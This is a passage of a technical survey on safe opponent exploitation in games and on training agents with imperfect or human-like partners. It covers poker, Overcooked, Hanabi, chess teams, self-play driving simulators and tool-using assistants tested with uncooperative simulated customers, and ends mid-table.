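An agent playing a restricted Nash response accepts some expected loss whenever its model of the opponent is wrong. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, studied how to exploit an opponent over a series of games without risking an expected payoff below the value of the game. Their method relies on "gifts", mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium policy. The agent keeps a running total of its gains from these gifts and departs from equilibrium only when the total covers the most it could lose.

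In the odd-move game, for example, the agent starts with a balance of 0 and answers "odd" with L, the safe reply. If the opponent plays "odd", it gives away 1 point, and the balance rises to 1. The agent can now risk the gamble G, which wins 4 if the opponent blunders and loses 1 otherwise. If the opponent replies correctly, the balance returns to 0 and the agent goes back to L. If the opponent blunders, the balance rises to 5 and the agent can keep gambling.

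A deceptive opponent could play "odd" once to invite the gamble and then reply correctly, but it would only win back the point it had just given away. An agent that always answers "odd" with G has no such limit on its losses.

The balance must not include winnings from luck. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the poker version, in which the agent sees the opponent's cards after each hand. The agent calculates its policy's expected winnings against an opponent who made the observed moves and would have played perfectly everywhere else. It adds to the balance only the amount by which these winnings exceed the value of the game. It then plays a full best response to its model of the opponent if the balance is at least as large as that response's exploitability. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) summarises another approach, in which the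 agent chooses the best response to the model from among strategies whose exploitability is within a changing limit.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even against uniformly random play. A strictly safe agent would therefore have to keep playing uniformly at random even after an opponent had played rock a hundred times.

This changes if the agent is willing to lose a small amount, say 1 point over the whole match. It can then play paper against an opponent that appears to always play rock. Each time the opponent plays rock, the agent wins a point that it can risk in a later round. If the opponent switches to scissors, the agent can return to uniform play as soon as it has lost its winnings and the original point. Its expected loss over the match never exceeds 1 point, while its profit against a genuine always-rock player grows with every round. *Best of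 Both Worlds* (2025) proves a result of this kind for repeated zero-sum games, showing that an agent can exploit weak strategies with essentially no expected risk.

The trade-off is therefore much milder in a long match against one opponent than in a single game against a stranger. An agent that faces a different opponent every time cannot use its gains from one opponent's mistakes to offset risks against another without giving up its guarantee against each of them.

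These guarantees are harder to obtain in large games, where nobody can compute an exact equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case score of the agent's usual policy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* similarly requires that trying to exploit an opponent not make the agent more exploitable than it already was. Such a guarantee is useful for a poker program that is already close to equilibrium, but it would be of little use to KataGo, which can already lose almost every game to a trained attacker.

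### Learning to recognise an opponent

An agent might avoid the trade-off by working out whom it is playing and changing its policy accordingly. It would then learn from the weak opponents in its training pool how to recognise flaws as well as how to exploit them.

*L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to be easy to adapt. The network plays a few games against an opponent, updates its weights, and plays again. Training rewards it for its results after the update. The method also trains the opponents, some to be as hard as possible for the updated network to exploit and others to act differently from one another.

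After three updates in Leduc poker, the network won an average of 1.34 per game from a player who always calls and 0.42 from a random player, and almost broke even (−0.03) with a near-equilibrium player. Wu and colleagues also adapted an older method that learns in the same way, but trained it on hand-written and randomly generated opponents. That network won 1.27 from the random player but lost 0.23 to the player who always calls and 0.77 to the near-equilibrium player. Learning to adapt to careless opponents did not prepare it for a good one, although the two methods also differed in other ways, so the choice of opponents may not explain the whole gap.

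An agent may have to start slightly away from equilibrium to adapt quickly. In rock-paper-scissors, L2E's starting policy settled close to the equilibrium of playing each move equally often, but did not match it. When Wu and colleagues trained a network to imitate that equilibrium exactly, it adapted much more slowly. A network that adapts easily may therefore be slightly exploitable before it has learned anything about its opponent.

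*AlphaExploitem* keeps the network's weights fixed and gives the agent a memory instead. One part of the network summarises the actions and revealed cards from each earlier hand against the current opponent, then combines the summaries. The rest processes the current hand. The agent trained against strong checkpoints of itself, a collection of older ones, and scripted players with common poker faults, such as raising almost every time or folding nearly every hand.

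In Leduc poker, the researchers tested the agent against the eight scripted players from training and twelve new ones. They then tested the same network without access to the record of earlier hands. The table shows average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last row shows the maximum possible winnings against each player, averaged across players.

| Policy | Eight training players | Twelve new players |
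|---|---|---|
| Agent with memory | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Same agent, memory hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Best response to each player | 1.53 | 1.92 |

Memory roughly doubled the agent's winnings. With its memory hidden, the agent did no better against new players than an equilibrium policy that had never practised against a weak opponent. A network that loses its memory might do worse than one built to work without it, but the agent with memory also outperformed a network trained on the same opponents without any.

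The agent exploited the training players more fully than the new ones, taking about 72% of the available profit from the training players and 60% from the new ones. Its winnings against the two groups were similar because the new players were easier to exploit. Many of the new players were variations on the old ones, including a "softer" version of the player who raises almost every time. The result shows that the agent can recognise related kinds of bad play, but not that it would recognise a completely unfamiliar kind.

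To check that exploiting weak players had not weakened the agent, the researchers matched it against a fixed equilibrium policy, and it nearly broke even. This does not measure exploitability, since a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against the equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors. The test is especially limited for an agent with a memory, because an attacker could show a large flaw until the agent adapts to it, then change its play. An equilibrium policy never does this, and the researchers did not train an attacker to do it. Some of the old checkpoints in the pool also had memories, which may have given the agent practice against opponents that adapt, but the Leduc tests used only players with fixed habits.

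### Opponents that pretend to be weak

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that an opponent can play one way at first and then exploit the response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured how much damage this could do in Leduc poker. Their agent counts how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations. It treats a habit as a flaw only when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from equilibrium play, and it assumes the smallest flaw consistent with that evidence. It then computes a restricted response to this cautious model.

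Before using a new policy, the agent calculates the policy's exact exploitability and rejects the policy if this exceeds 0.15 chips per hand. An incorrect model can therefore reduce the agent's profit, but the agent's expected loss cannot exceed that limit, apart from a small numerical error. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit even to policies that an agent uses only to learn about its opponent.

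Li and Huang tested the agent against a decoy that first played badly and then switched to the best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without the limit. Recognition alone made the system far more vulnerable than an equilibrium policy, which would have lost nothing.

The limit also restricts profit. Against 24 scripted opponents, the agent won an average of 0.21 chips per hand by the end of an 800-hand match, compared with 1.17 for a best responder that knew each opponent's policy in advance. The amount it could safely win varied widely by opponent. Against one player who called far too often, a restricted response captured 46% of the best response's profit and was 6% as exploitable. A response within the limit could win almost nothing from a player close to equilibrium. The full best response to that player was the most exploitable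 in the comparison, because even a very small flaw can make an extreme reply the most profitable one.

Small flaws also take a long time to confirm. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of the equilibrium rate of 10%, the agent needs to observe that kind of situation about 1,000 times to confirm the flaw, but it comes up only tens of times in an 800-hand match. Among 12 opponents whose flaws were spread over many decisions, the agent had enough evidence to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

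A network that has practised against a pool of weak players can act on less evidence, because it has learned which flaws tend to occur together. After a few reckless raises, it can guess how the opponent will play in situations it has not yet seen. That guess depends on the opponent resembling someone in the pool, and a decoy can exploit this. Li and Huang's check would catch an overly risky response in Leduc poker, where the exact calculation takes about three milliseconds. In Go or no-limit Texas hold'em, that calculation is infeasible, so a developer could not use it to certify that a response is safe.

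## Do artificial mistakes prepare an agent for human ones?

An agent that learns about weak players from a training pool relies on new players resembling those in the pool. In cooperative games, supporters of training with imperfect partners disagree about how close this resemblance must be. Some think almost any imperfection is enough, because any mistake leads the learner into situations that skilled play avoids. Others think the mistakes must resemble human ones, because the learner also has to predict which mistake its partner will make next.

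Suppose a chef can leave an onion next to its partner or across the room. If the partner uses it, the team gains 4 points for the near onion and 5 for the far one, because leaving it across the room saves the chef a walk. With a partner who overlooks a random 20% of onions, the far spot is better, averaging 4 points to the near spot's 3.2. But a person might never overlook a near onion and overlook 40% of far ones, which would make the near spot better, by an average of 4 points to 3. Practice with the random partner would teach the chef how to deal with forgotten onions, but it would also teach the chef to leave onions across the room, where this person would overlook them more often.

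### Practising with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each of five Overcooked kitchens. They trained one network to imitate the players in half of the recordings and used it as a training partner. A second network, trained on the other half, served as a test partner.

They then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent, trained by self-play, in a pool of agents that learned together, or with the imitation. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the test seems to have treated each person's games in different kitchens as independent, which would overstate the certainty.

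Self-play agents often failed because they had learned to play with partners that shared their habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. The agent trained with the imitation of human play used both pots.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitation was more random than a self-play partner, so it may have helped by showing the learner more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program had similar trouble with unfamiliar partners, even though it works out each move afresh and doesn't depend on practice.

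The planner could also do badly when its model of people was slightly wrong. It did well with the test partner when it had an exact model of that partner. When it relied on the other imitation instead, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse than a planner that assumed perfect play.

The trial with people did not separate the effect of human likeness from that of randomness, because no agent trained with a partner that was equally random but unlike a person. Later results favoured artificial partners. Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data, did better with people than an agent trained with an imitation of a person, and E3T did well after training with partners whose mistakes were purely random.

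### Generating new partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* compares human and artificial sources of partners more directly. Its method, GAMMA, trains one network to summarise a player's style in a recorded game as 16 numbers and another to predict the player's actions from those numbers and the game so far. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, which may combine habits from several recorded players.

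The recordings can come from people or from a pool of artificial agents. A third version learns from an artificial pool, adjusts the model with a small number of human games, and then generates partners close to human play. If $z$ is the list of 16 numbers and $\bar z$ is its average over the human games, this version draws

$$z\sim\mathcal N(\bar z, I),$$

a bell-shaped distribution centred on the human average.

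Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent in random order. The games used two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, players can carry onions around a central counter or pass them across it. Multi-strategy Counter adds tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table shows average team scores, first for agents trained directly with each source of partners, then for agents trained with partners generated from that source.

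| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| Pool with clashing conventions | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Pool rewarded for varied actions | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Varied pool and human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

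Agents trained directly with an imitation of people did better in the tomato kitchen than agents trained with any of the three artificial pools. They did worse than agents trained with two of those pools in the Counter Circuit kitchen, where Carroll and colleagues had found that their imitation predicted people poorly. Generated partners raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, and six of those increases were significant.

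The best agent used human data, but it scored only 10 and 5 points higher than an agent whose partners all came from the varied pool. The 5-point gap is well within the margin of error. According to the paper's text, the best agent beat the strongest earlier method by 60% and 43%, but according to its table of scores, the margins were 20% and 9%.

A generative model cannot make up for a pool that lacks an important strategy. The pool with clashing conventions contained no agents that used tomatoes, so its generated partners never used them either, and both agents trained from it did badly with people in the tomato kitchen.

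Fictitious Co-Play did poorly here, although it succeeded in DeepMind's trial. This pool came from eight training runs, compared with DeepMind's 32, which may explain some of the difference.

### Following a partner who changes strategy

People also change how they play during a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) extends GAMMA by sorting artificial partners into $K$ styles and training an agent to respond to each. During a game, the agent compares its partner's actions with what each style would predict. If style $c$ gave the latest action probability $p_c$, its weight $w_c$ changes in two steps:

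$$\tilde w_c=\frac{w_c\,p_c^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{\eta}},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The first step shifts weight toward styles that predicted the action well, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. The second gives every style a small share of the total weight, so the agent never rules one out. The agent then plays its response to the style with the highest weight.

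Suppose there are two styles, and each action the partner takes has a probability of 0.8 under its true style and 0.2 under the other. With $\eta=1$ and no sharing, 20 actions in the first style leave the second with a weight of about one in a trillion. If the partner then switches to the second style, it takes 21 more actions for that style to have the larger weight. With $\alpha=0.02$, it takes only three.

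In the trial, 119 people each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, partnered with the new agent, GAMMA, and an agent trained directly on the artificial pool. None of the three agents had trained on human data. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other two. The trial therefore supports training with artificial partners, as long as the agent can work out which of them a person resembles.

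The method did worse than direct training when paired with other artificial agents in a kitchen where neither chef can make soup alone, scoring between 34 and 57, depending on the pool, compared with 50 to 79. The researchers attribute the lower scores to its unskilled training partners, much as random actions held E3T back in a similar kitchen.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training one agent in many kitchens might force self-play to find habits that people share. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent practises only with itself, but the layout changes from game to game.

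The first experiment used a small game in which two agents must stand on different goal squares. If the squares are fixed, agents trained by self-play can settle on a private convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down". This rule is useless if the squares and starting positions keep moving. The agent trained on changing layouts scored 0.93 with new partners on a layout it had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. A Fictitious Co-Play agent adapted to new partners on the layout it had trained on but failed when the squares moved.

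Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable Overcooked kitchens, and gave every method 3 billion training steps. In their trial with people, the agent trained across many kitchens scored higher than agents trained with pools of partners, and participants rated it above every other method. Its training partner was neither deliberately weak nor modelled on people, so the result favours the view that exposure to many situations matters more than exposure to human-like mistakes.

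Changing the layout does not always prevent private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, from November 2026, uses a game in which two agents must choose the same goal. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts did well with new goal positions, but when their partners were also new, they scored only about half as much as agents trained with the paper's method.

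That method trains six agents by self-play across many kitchens and keeps an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each. A new agent then trains with these partners, also across many kitchens, and learns to predict what the next moment of the game will look like. To do this well, it has to anticipate its partner's actions. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

The researchers recruited 73 people and assigned each to Counter Circuit or another ring-shaped kitchen. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others in both kitchens, even though it had never trained in either. Four of the other five agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. Participants also rated the new agent more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

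Within a single kitchen, its partners were about as varied as Fictitious Co-Play's and less varied than the pool with clashing conventions. They scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently the agents in a pool act in the same situation, compared with 0.31 and 0.43. The number of kitchens and the prediction task therefore probably contributed more to the result than extra variety among partners.

The new agent also appears to keep track of its partner's skill. A simple classifier could use the agent's internal activity to classify the partner as an early, middle or late checkpoint, and it became more accurate as the game went on. Accuracy did not improve in the same test on the agent trained by self-play across kitchens.

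The agent acted on this information. In one situation, a pot held two onions and a closer pot held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually put its onion in the closer pot, leaving the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it preferred to walk to the fuller pot and complete the soup itself.

The researchers applied the classifier, trained only on artificial partners, to games with people. The people it labelled as late checkpoints reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. Half-trained networks and inexperienced people may therefore play alike in some ways, but the relationship between label and experience was loose, and experience is only a rough measure of skill.

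### Partners with human reaction times

In October 2026, Simmons, De Ath and Everson took the opposite approach and built human limits into the partners in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. Their game is a simulated moon landing in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

Each partner reacts to what it sees after an average delay of 140–190 milliseconds. It then has to wait before starting another action, and holds every button for at least 80 milliseconds. It also misses small changes in speed or tilt. The researchers took these limits from studies of human perception and movement, and varied them between partners.

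In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone. Overall, the limited partners played more like these people than unlimited agents did. On a distance measure combining 22 features of play, the limited partners were 4.1 from the people and the unlimited agents were 7.4, while two random halves of the human group were about 1.2 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times per second, compared with 1.6 for the limited partners and 6.1 for the unlimited agents. But the limited partners corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, while people took 286.

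The researchers compared four sources of training partners. Three supplied a pool of 45 partners, while in the fourth each agent learned together with its own partner. The researchers trained ten main-engine agents for each source and tested them with new partners from all four.

| Training partners | Score with new partners from the same source | Score with partners from the other three |
|---|---|---|
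| Human-like limits | 203 | 267 |
| Population-based training | 278 | 243 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280 | 233 |
| Agents that learn together | 243 | 223 |

Only the first agent scored higher with partners from other sources, because it was moving from the limited partners, with whom every agent scored lowest. Its score did not differ significantly from that of the population-based training agent or the Fictitious Co-Play agent when each pair was compared with the same partners, all from sources new to both agents. Practising with partners that had human-like limits had neither helped nor hurt the first agent with other artificial partners.

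It was still unknown whether training with artificial mistakes helps an agent play with people. Simmons and colleagues planned a study in which 100 people would play alone and with each of the four kinds of agent. The study would also test whether cross-play had ranked the agents correctly.

### Human conventions in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built test partners from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on a Hanabi website. They trained neural networks to imitate the players, then improved the networks by self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits.

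Researchers who enter the challenge get only 3,079 of the games and cannot download the test partners. The table shows average scores in the two-player game, where the maximum is 25 and three mistakes reduce the score to 0.

| Training method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to an imitation | About 101,000 | 22.6 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 |
| Best response to an imitation | 1,858 | 19.4 |
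| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.1 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to take hints at face value before it builds any conventions on them. It did better than any method limited to the 1,858 public games, so an agent can get close to human conventions without learning from human play. Fictitious Co-Play's 144 checkpoints helped much less. An agent can learn to deal with a partner who stands in its way by training with weak checkpoints, but it cannot learn what a human hint means from them.

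The best score overstates the benefit of human data, because that agent's training partner and the test partners came from the same recordings. In the three-player game, the agent trained with a partner that imitated the smaller public set scored only 11.9, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 11.6. Dizdarević and colleagues left games with live human players to future work.

### A strong chess engine with a weak teammate

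*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) studied teams in which a strong chess engine plays alongside a much weaker player. The weaker player, Maia, is a network trained to imitate human players rated at about the 20th percentile on a popular chess site. In the "tag team" format, a coin toss before each move decides which teammate makes it, and the two cannot consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses the move.

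The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero and far stronger than any person. The researchers built three engines to replace Leela as the strong teammate. One searches ahead using only Maia's evaluations. Another is Leela retrained on 10,000 games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

The third engine looks two turns ahead, using models of all the other players. In the tag-team format, it considers the four equally likely results $s$ of the next two coin tosses and chooses the move $m$ that maximises

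$$\frac14\sum_s w(m,s),$$

where $w$ is the team's estimated chance of winning. The table shows each engine's share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Strong teammate | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with Maia's judgement | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Two-turn look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Leela retrained with Maia | 55.0% | 55.0% | 4.5–12.5% |
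| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines were better teammates than Leela, although Leela beat them decisively in ordinary chess. Similarity to Maia was not enough to make a good teammate, since a second Maia did very poorly in the strong teammate's role.

The advantage came partly from cooperating with the teammate and partly from exploiting the other team's Maia, a weak opponent. A version of the look-ahead engine designed only to help its teammate won 57.0% of the points, while one designed only to set traps for the opposing Maia won 62.5%.

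Hamade and colleagues also tested whether an engine prepared for one kind of mistake could handle a different kind. They replaced Maia with a weakened version of the conventional engine Stockfish, which played in a very different style. The look-ahead engine designed for Maia won 66.5% with Maia but only 44.0% with the weakened Stockfish. One designed for the weakened Stockfish won 55.0% with it but only 43.5% with Maia. Since the two weak players were about equally strong, this is good evidence that the kind of mistake matters as well as the amount.

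The look-ahead engine had an advantage even when its model only approximated the weak player. The researchers replaced Maia with 23 networks, each imitating one person, and gave the engine only a general model of players with a similar rating. It won a median of 53.3% and was significantly ahead with 18 of the 23. Every weak player was a program, so the study did not test whether people could follow up the engines' moves.

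### From test scores to real partners

The same agent has sometimes come first in both cross-play and trials with people. This was true of the agent trained with varied partners and kitchens, and of State-Blocked Coordination. But each method's developers ran these comparisons, and agreement on the top agent does not show that cross-play would rank the others correctly.

Tests with models that imitate people can also mislead. In the GAMMA study, an agent trained with human games and a varied pool had no great advantage over an agent trained directly with an imitation model when the test partner was also an imitation model. The second agent had practised with a partner much like the one in the test. With people in Counter Circuit, the first agent scored 91 and the second scored 54. Yu and colleagues found that imitation models divided the cooking and deliveries in only some of the ways that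 people did.

Unlike the imitations in these tests, people also adapt. Carroll and colleagues think this explains why the gaps between their agents were smaller with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way.

Even when agents are tested with people, their ranking may change from one kitchen to another. In the GAMMA study, the rankings of nine agents in two kitchens had a correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. The agent trained directly with an imitation came third in one kitchen and eighth in the other. A single cross-play ranking averaged over several kitchens cannot match both orders. Cross-play is therefore better for identifying agents that fail with strangers than for choosing among the rest.

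Participants' ratings usually followed the scores, with some exceptions. In the tomato kitchen, people preferred the agent trained with partners generated from human games, which scored 78, to the one trained directly with an imitation, which scored 85. The agent that follows changes of strategy scored significantly higher than GAMMA, but participants rated it significantly higher on trust and team fluency only in comparison with the agent trained directly on the pool.

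A team can score well because the person does most of the work or learns to keep out of the agent's way, so a high score does not guarantee that the agent is a pleasant partner. In the GAMMA study, people praised agents that adapted to them and acted predictably, and complained that some other agents moved onions around for no reason. The researchers suspect this happened when people did things those agents had not encountered in training.

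## Unpredictable people in driving and in conversations with AI assistants

Unlike people in cooperative games, who share the agent's goal, other drivers and the customers of an AI assistant have their own goals, though they rarely want the agent to fail. Their mistakes can still hurt it, as when a driver brakes without warning and the car behind cannot stop. Developers in both fields have found that agents used to predictable partners do worse with unpredictable ones, but they disagree about whether training with unpredictable partners solves the problem.

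### Racing against drivers who brake early

Sony AI built the program Gran Turismo Sophy to race against people in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* why racing only against copies of itself left the program poorly prepared for human opponents. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the program would. If the program is close behind and does not expect this, it hits the other car and receives a penalty.

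Suppose two cars approach a corner at the same speed, 4 metres apart, and both brake as hard as their tyres allow, slowing by 20 metres per second every second. If the leader brakes 0.2 seconds early, the follower is closing at 4 metres per second by the time it brakes too. The follower cannot brake harder, so it hits the leader about 0.9 seconds later. A copy of the follower's program would have braked at the expected moment, so self-play never penalises the program for following this closely.

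The developers therefore added agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers as opponents. They also scripted some opponents to follow particular lines. To overtake on a long straight, for example, a driver first has to drive in the low-pressure air behind another car. If that car always keeps right in training, the program learns to pass only on the left, and a person can block it by keeping left.

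In July 2021, four copies of the program lost a team event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. The program won the October rematch by 104 points to 52. In between, the developers had improved the pool of training opponents, but they had also enlarged the network and changed the training, inputs and rewards, so the two results don't show how much the improved pool contributed.

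A separate experiment showed that the choice of opponents matters. An agent trained only against the game's computer drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. But the experiment had no agent trained only against copies of itself, and it scored each agent in races against the October program instead of against people, so the case against pure self-play here rests on the developers' account of what went wrong.

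Even the mixed pool did not fully prepare the program for people. Eight copies could take the first bends of the Le Mans circuit fairly smoothly, but starts against human drivers were chaotic. The developers used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres of the October race. The program's leading car still collided with a human driver in those bends and fell to last place, but it recovered and won.

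### Road traffic with randomised manners

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built by researchers at Apple for ordinary roads, where there is more traffic than in a race and it doesn't all go the same way. One network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them on a map. The simulator gives each road user a random destination, size and set of reward weights, which determine its penalties for collisions, running red lights or leaving its lane. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others.

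The resulting self-play deliberately includes bad drivers. Some are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Most are closer to off-meta opponents than to erratic ones, since a driver who ignores a red light is still competently pursuing its own goals.

Trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and no human driving data, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 situations. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the rest, another car swerved into it or the situation began with a collision already under way.

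These tests involve less human behavior than they seem to. In Waymax, the other cars follow the paths of recorded drivers, but a simple rule for keeping a safe distance sets their speed. In nuPlan, another of the benchmarks, they follow the middle of the lane. The researchers also report an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents in their own simulator, but for that test they set every road user's weights to put safety first. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the policy copes with reckless drivers.

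Cusumano-Towner and colleagues included badly behaved drivers in a successful system, but their main analysis has no version trained without them, so it can't show how much those drivers contributed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a later attempt to build on the method, which trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, again with varied reward weights. The policies showed the intended range of driving styles, but they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, ignored stop signs and scored below Gigaflow on two benchmarks. Randomising driving styles was evidently not enough by itself, although this project also used only one map and the paper lists scale among its main problems.

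The variety in Gigaflow may also be narrower than it looks. *SHRED* (2026) notes that its pedestrians, cyclists and cars all move according to the same vehicle model and choose goals in the same way. *DriveZero* (2026) questions the need for self-play on roads. Its researchers trained one policy to drive a single car in mixed traffic and another to drive up to ten of the surrounding cars as well. The second did about as well as the first, with no consistent advantage, even after twice as many training updates.

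### Keeping self-play close to human driving

Private conventions learned in self-play would be dangerous on a road, for example if every copy of the policy learned to drive on the wrong side. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) addressed this in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* by penalising the policy for departing from human driving. Their simulator was slow, so they could train on only 200 traffic situations.

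Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with about 140 times as much simulated experience in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They first train a network $\tau$ to imitate a small sample of recorded drivers, then freeze it. The driving policy $\pi$ learns by self-play to minimise

$$L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tau(\cdot\mid o),\,\pi(\cdot\mid o))\big].$$

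The first term is the ordinary training loss, $o$ is what the driver observes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The imitation network acts like the magnet in regularised self-play, but it pulls the policy towards human habits instead of random moves. The penalty is largest where the policy gives a very low probability to something people often do, such as waiting for another car to pass.

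The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 recorded traffic situations of nine seconds each, with everyone else repeating their recorded movements. Recorded drivers cannot react and sometimes hit the test car from behind, so the table counts only collisions that the policy caused. The last column gives the share of trips that reached their destination without leaving the road or colliding with anything, whoever was at fault.

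| Human driving data | Collisions caused | Trips leaving the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of human driving cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but it also more than doubled the share of trips that left the road, so the share completed safely hardly changed. The remaining at-fault collisions were milder. The share with a change of speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

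Because the same training ran with and without the human data, this experiment isolates the effect of the penalty, but not the effect of meeting erratic drivers. The policy controls every car in training, so the penalty changes both the learner's own driving and the traffic around it. That traffic becomes more humanlike, but is not made deliberately worse. Some of the benefit may come from slower driving, since trips took an average of 64 steps with the penalty and 38 without it.

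The researchers also trained agents directly among recorded drivers. These agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with recorded traffic, less often than any self-play policy, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests when copies of the same agent drove every car. As in Singh's paint game, agents did best with the kind of partner they had practised with. A recorded driver never gives way to the agent, so practice among recordings cannot teach an agent how others respond to it.

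Human data may also limit a policy. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that the 2024 method ties driving to the recorded examples when self-play could explore beyond them. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger model of human driving as its reference, but it also replays recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A human reference also doesn't prepare a car for everything people do. In the 200 most difficult situations that Cornelisse and colleagues could find, some with drivers cutting in abruptly, their policies caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases.

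### Assistants and difficult customers

AI assistants that book trains or change orders face a similar problem. Developers usually train and test them with another language model playing customers who are polite and state everything clearly. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated less cooperative customers in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. Some ask for services the assistant cannot provide, some wander off the subject and complain if the assistant ignores them, some get angry at delays, and some send messages that are very short or cut off halfway.

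The simulator ensures that each customer eventually supplies all the information the task requires, so missing information cannot explain an assistant's failure. The researchers tested five language models on two sets of tasks. Customers who wandered off the subject lowered success the most, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative customers. Angry customers lowered it less, but they led the models to apologise more, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed for each task.

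Difficult customers lowered some models' completion rates much more than others'. GPT-4.1-mini completed 92.7% of travel and restaurant bookings with cooperative customers and at least 88.2% with each difficult kind, but only 76.1% when customers both digressed and sent incomplete messages. Incomplete messages alone lowered Qwen3-30b-a3b's rate from 48.3% to 26.1%. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may overstate the difficulty for current assistants.

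Shim and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model on example conversations that either had only cooperative customers or included equal shares of the four difficult kinds. The table shows the percentage of bookings completed.

| Simulated customer | Trained with cooperative customers only | Difficult customers included |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2 | 85.7 |
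| Digresses | 83.1 | 87.4 |
| Impatient | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Sends incomplete messages | 73.0 | 78.4 |

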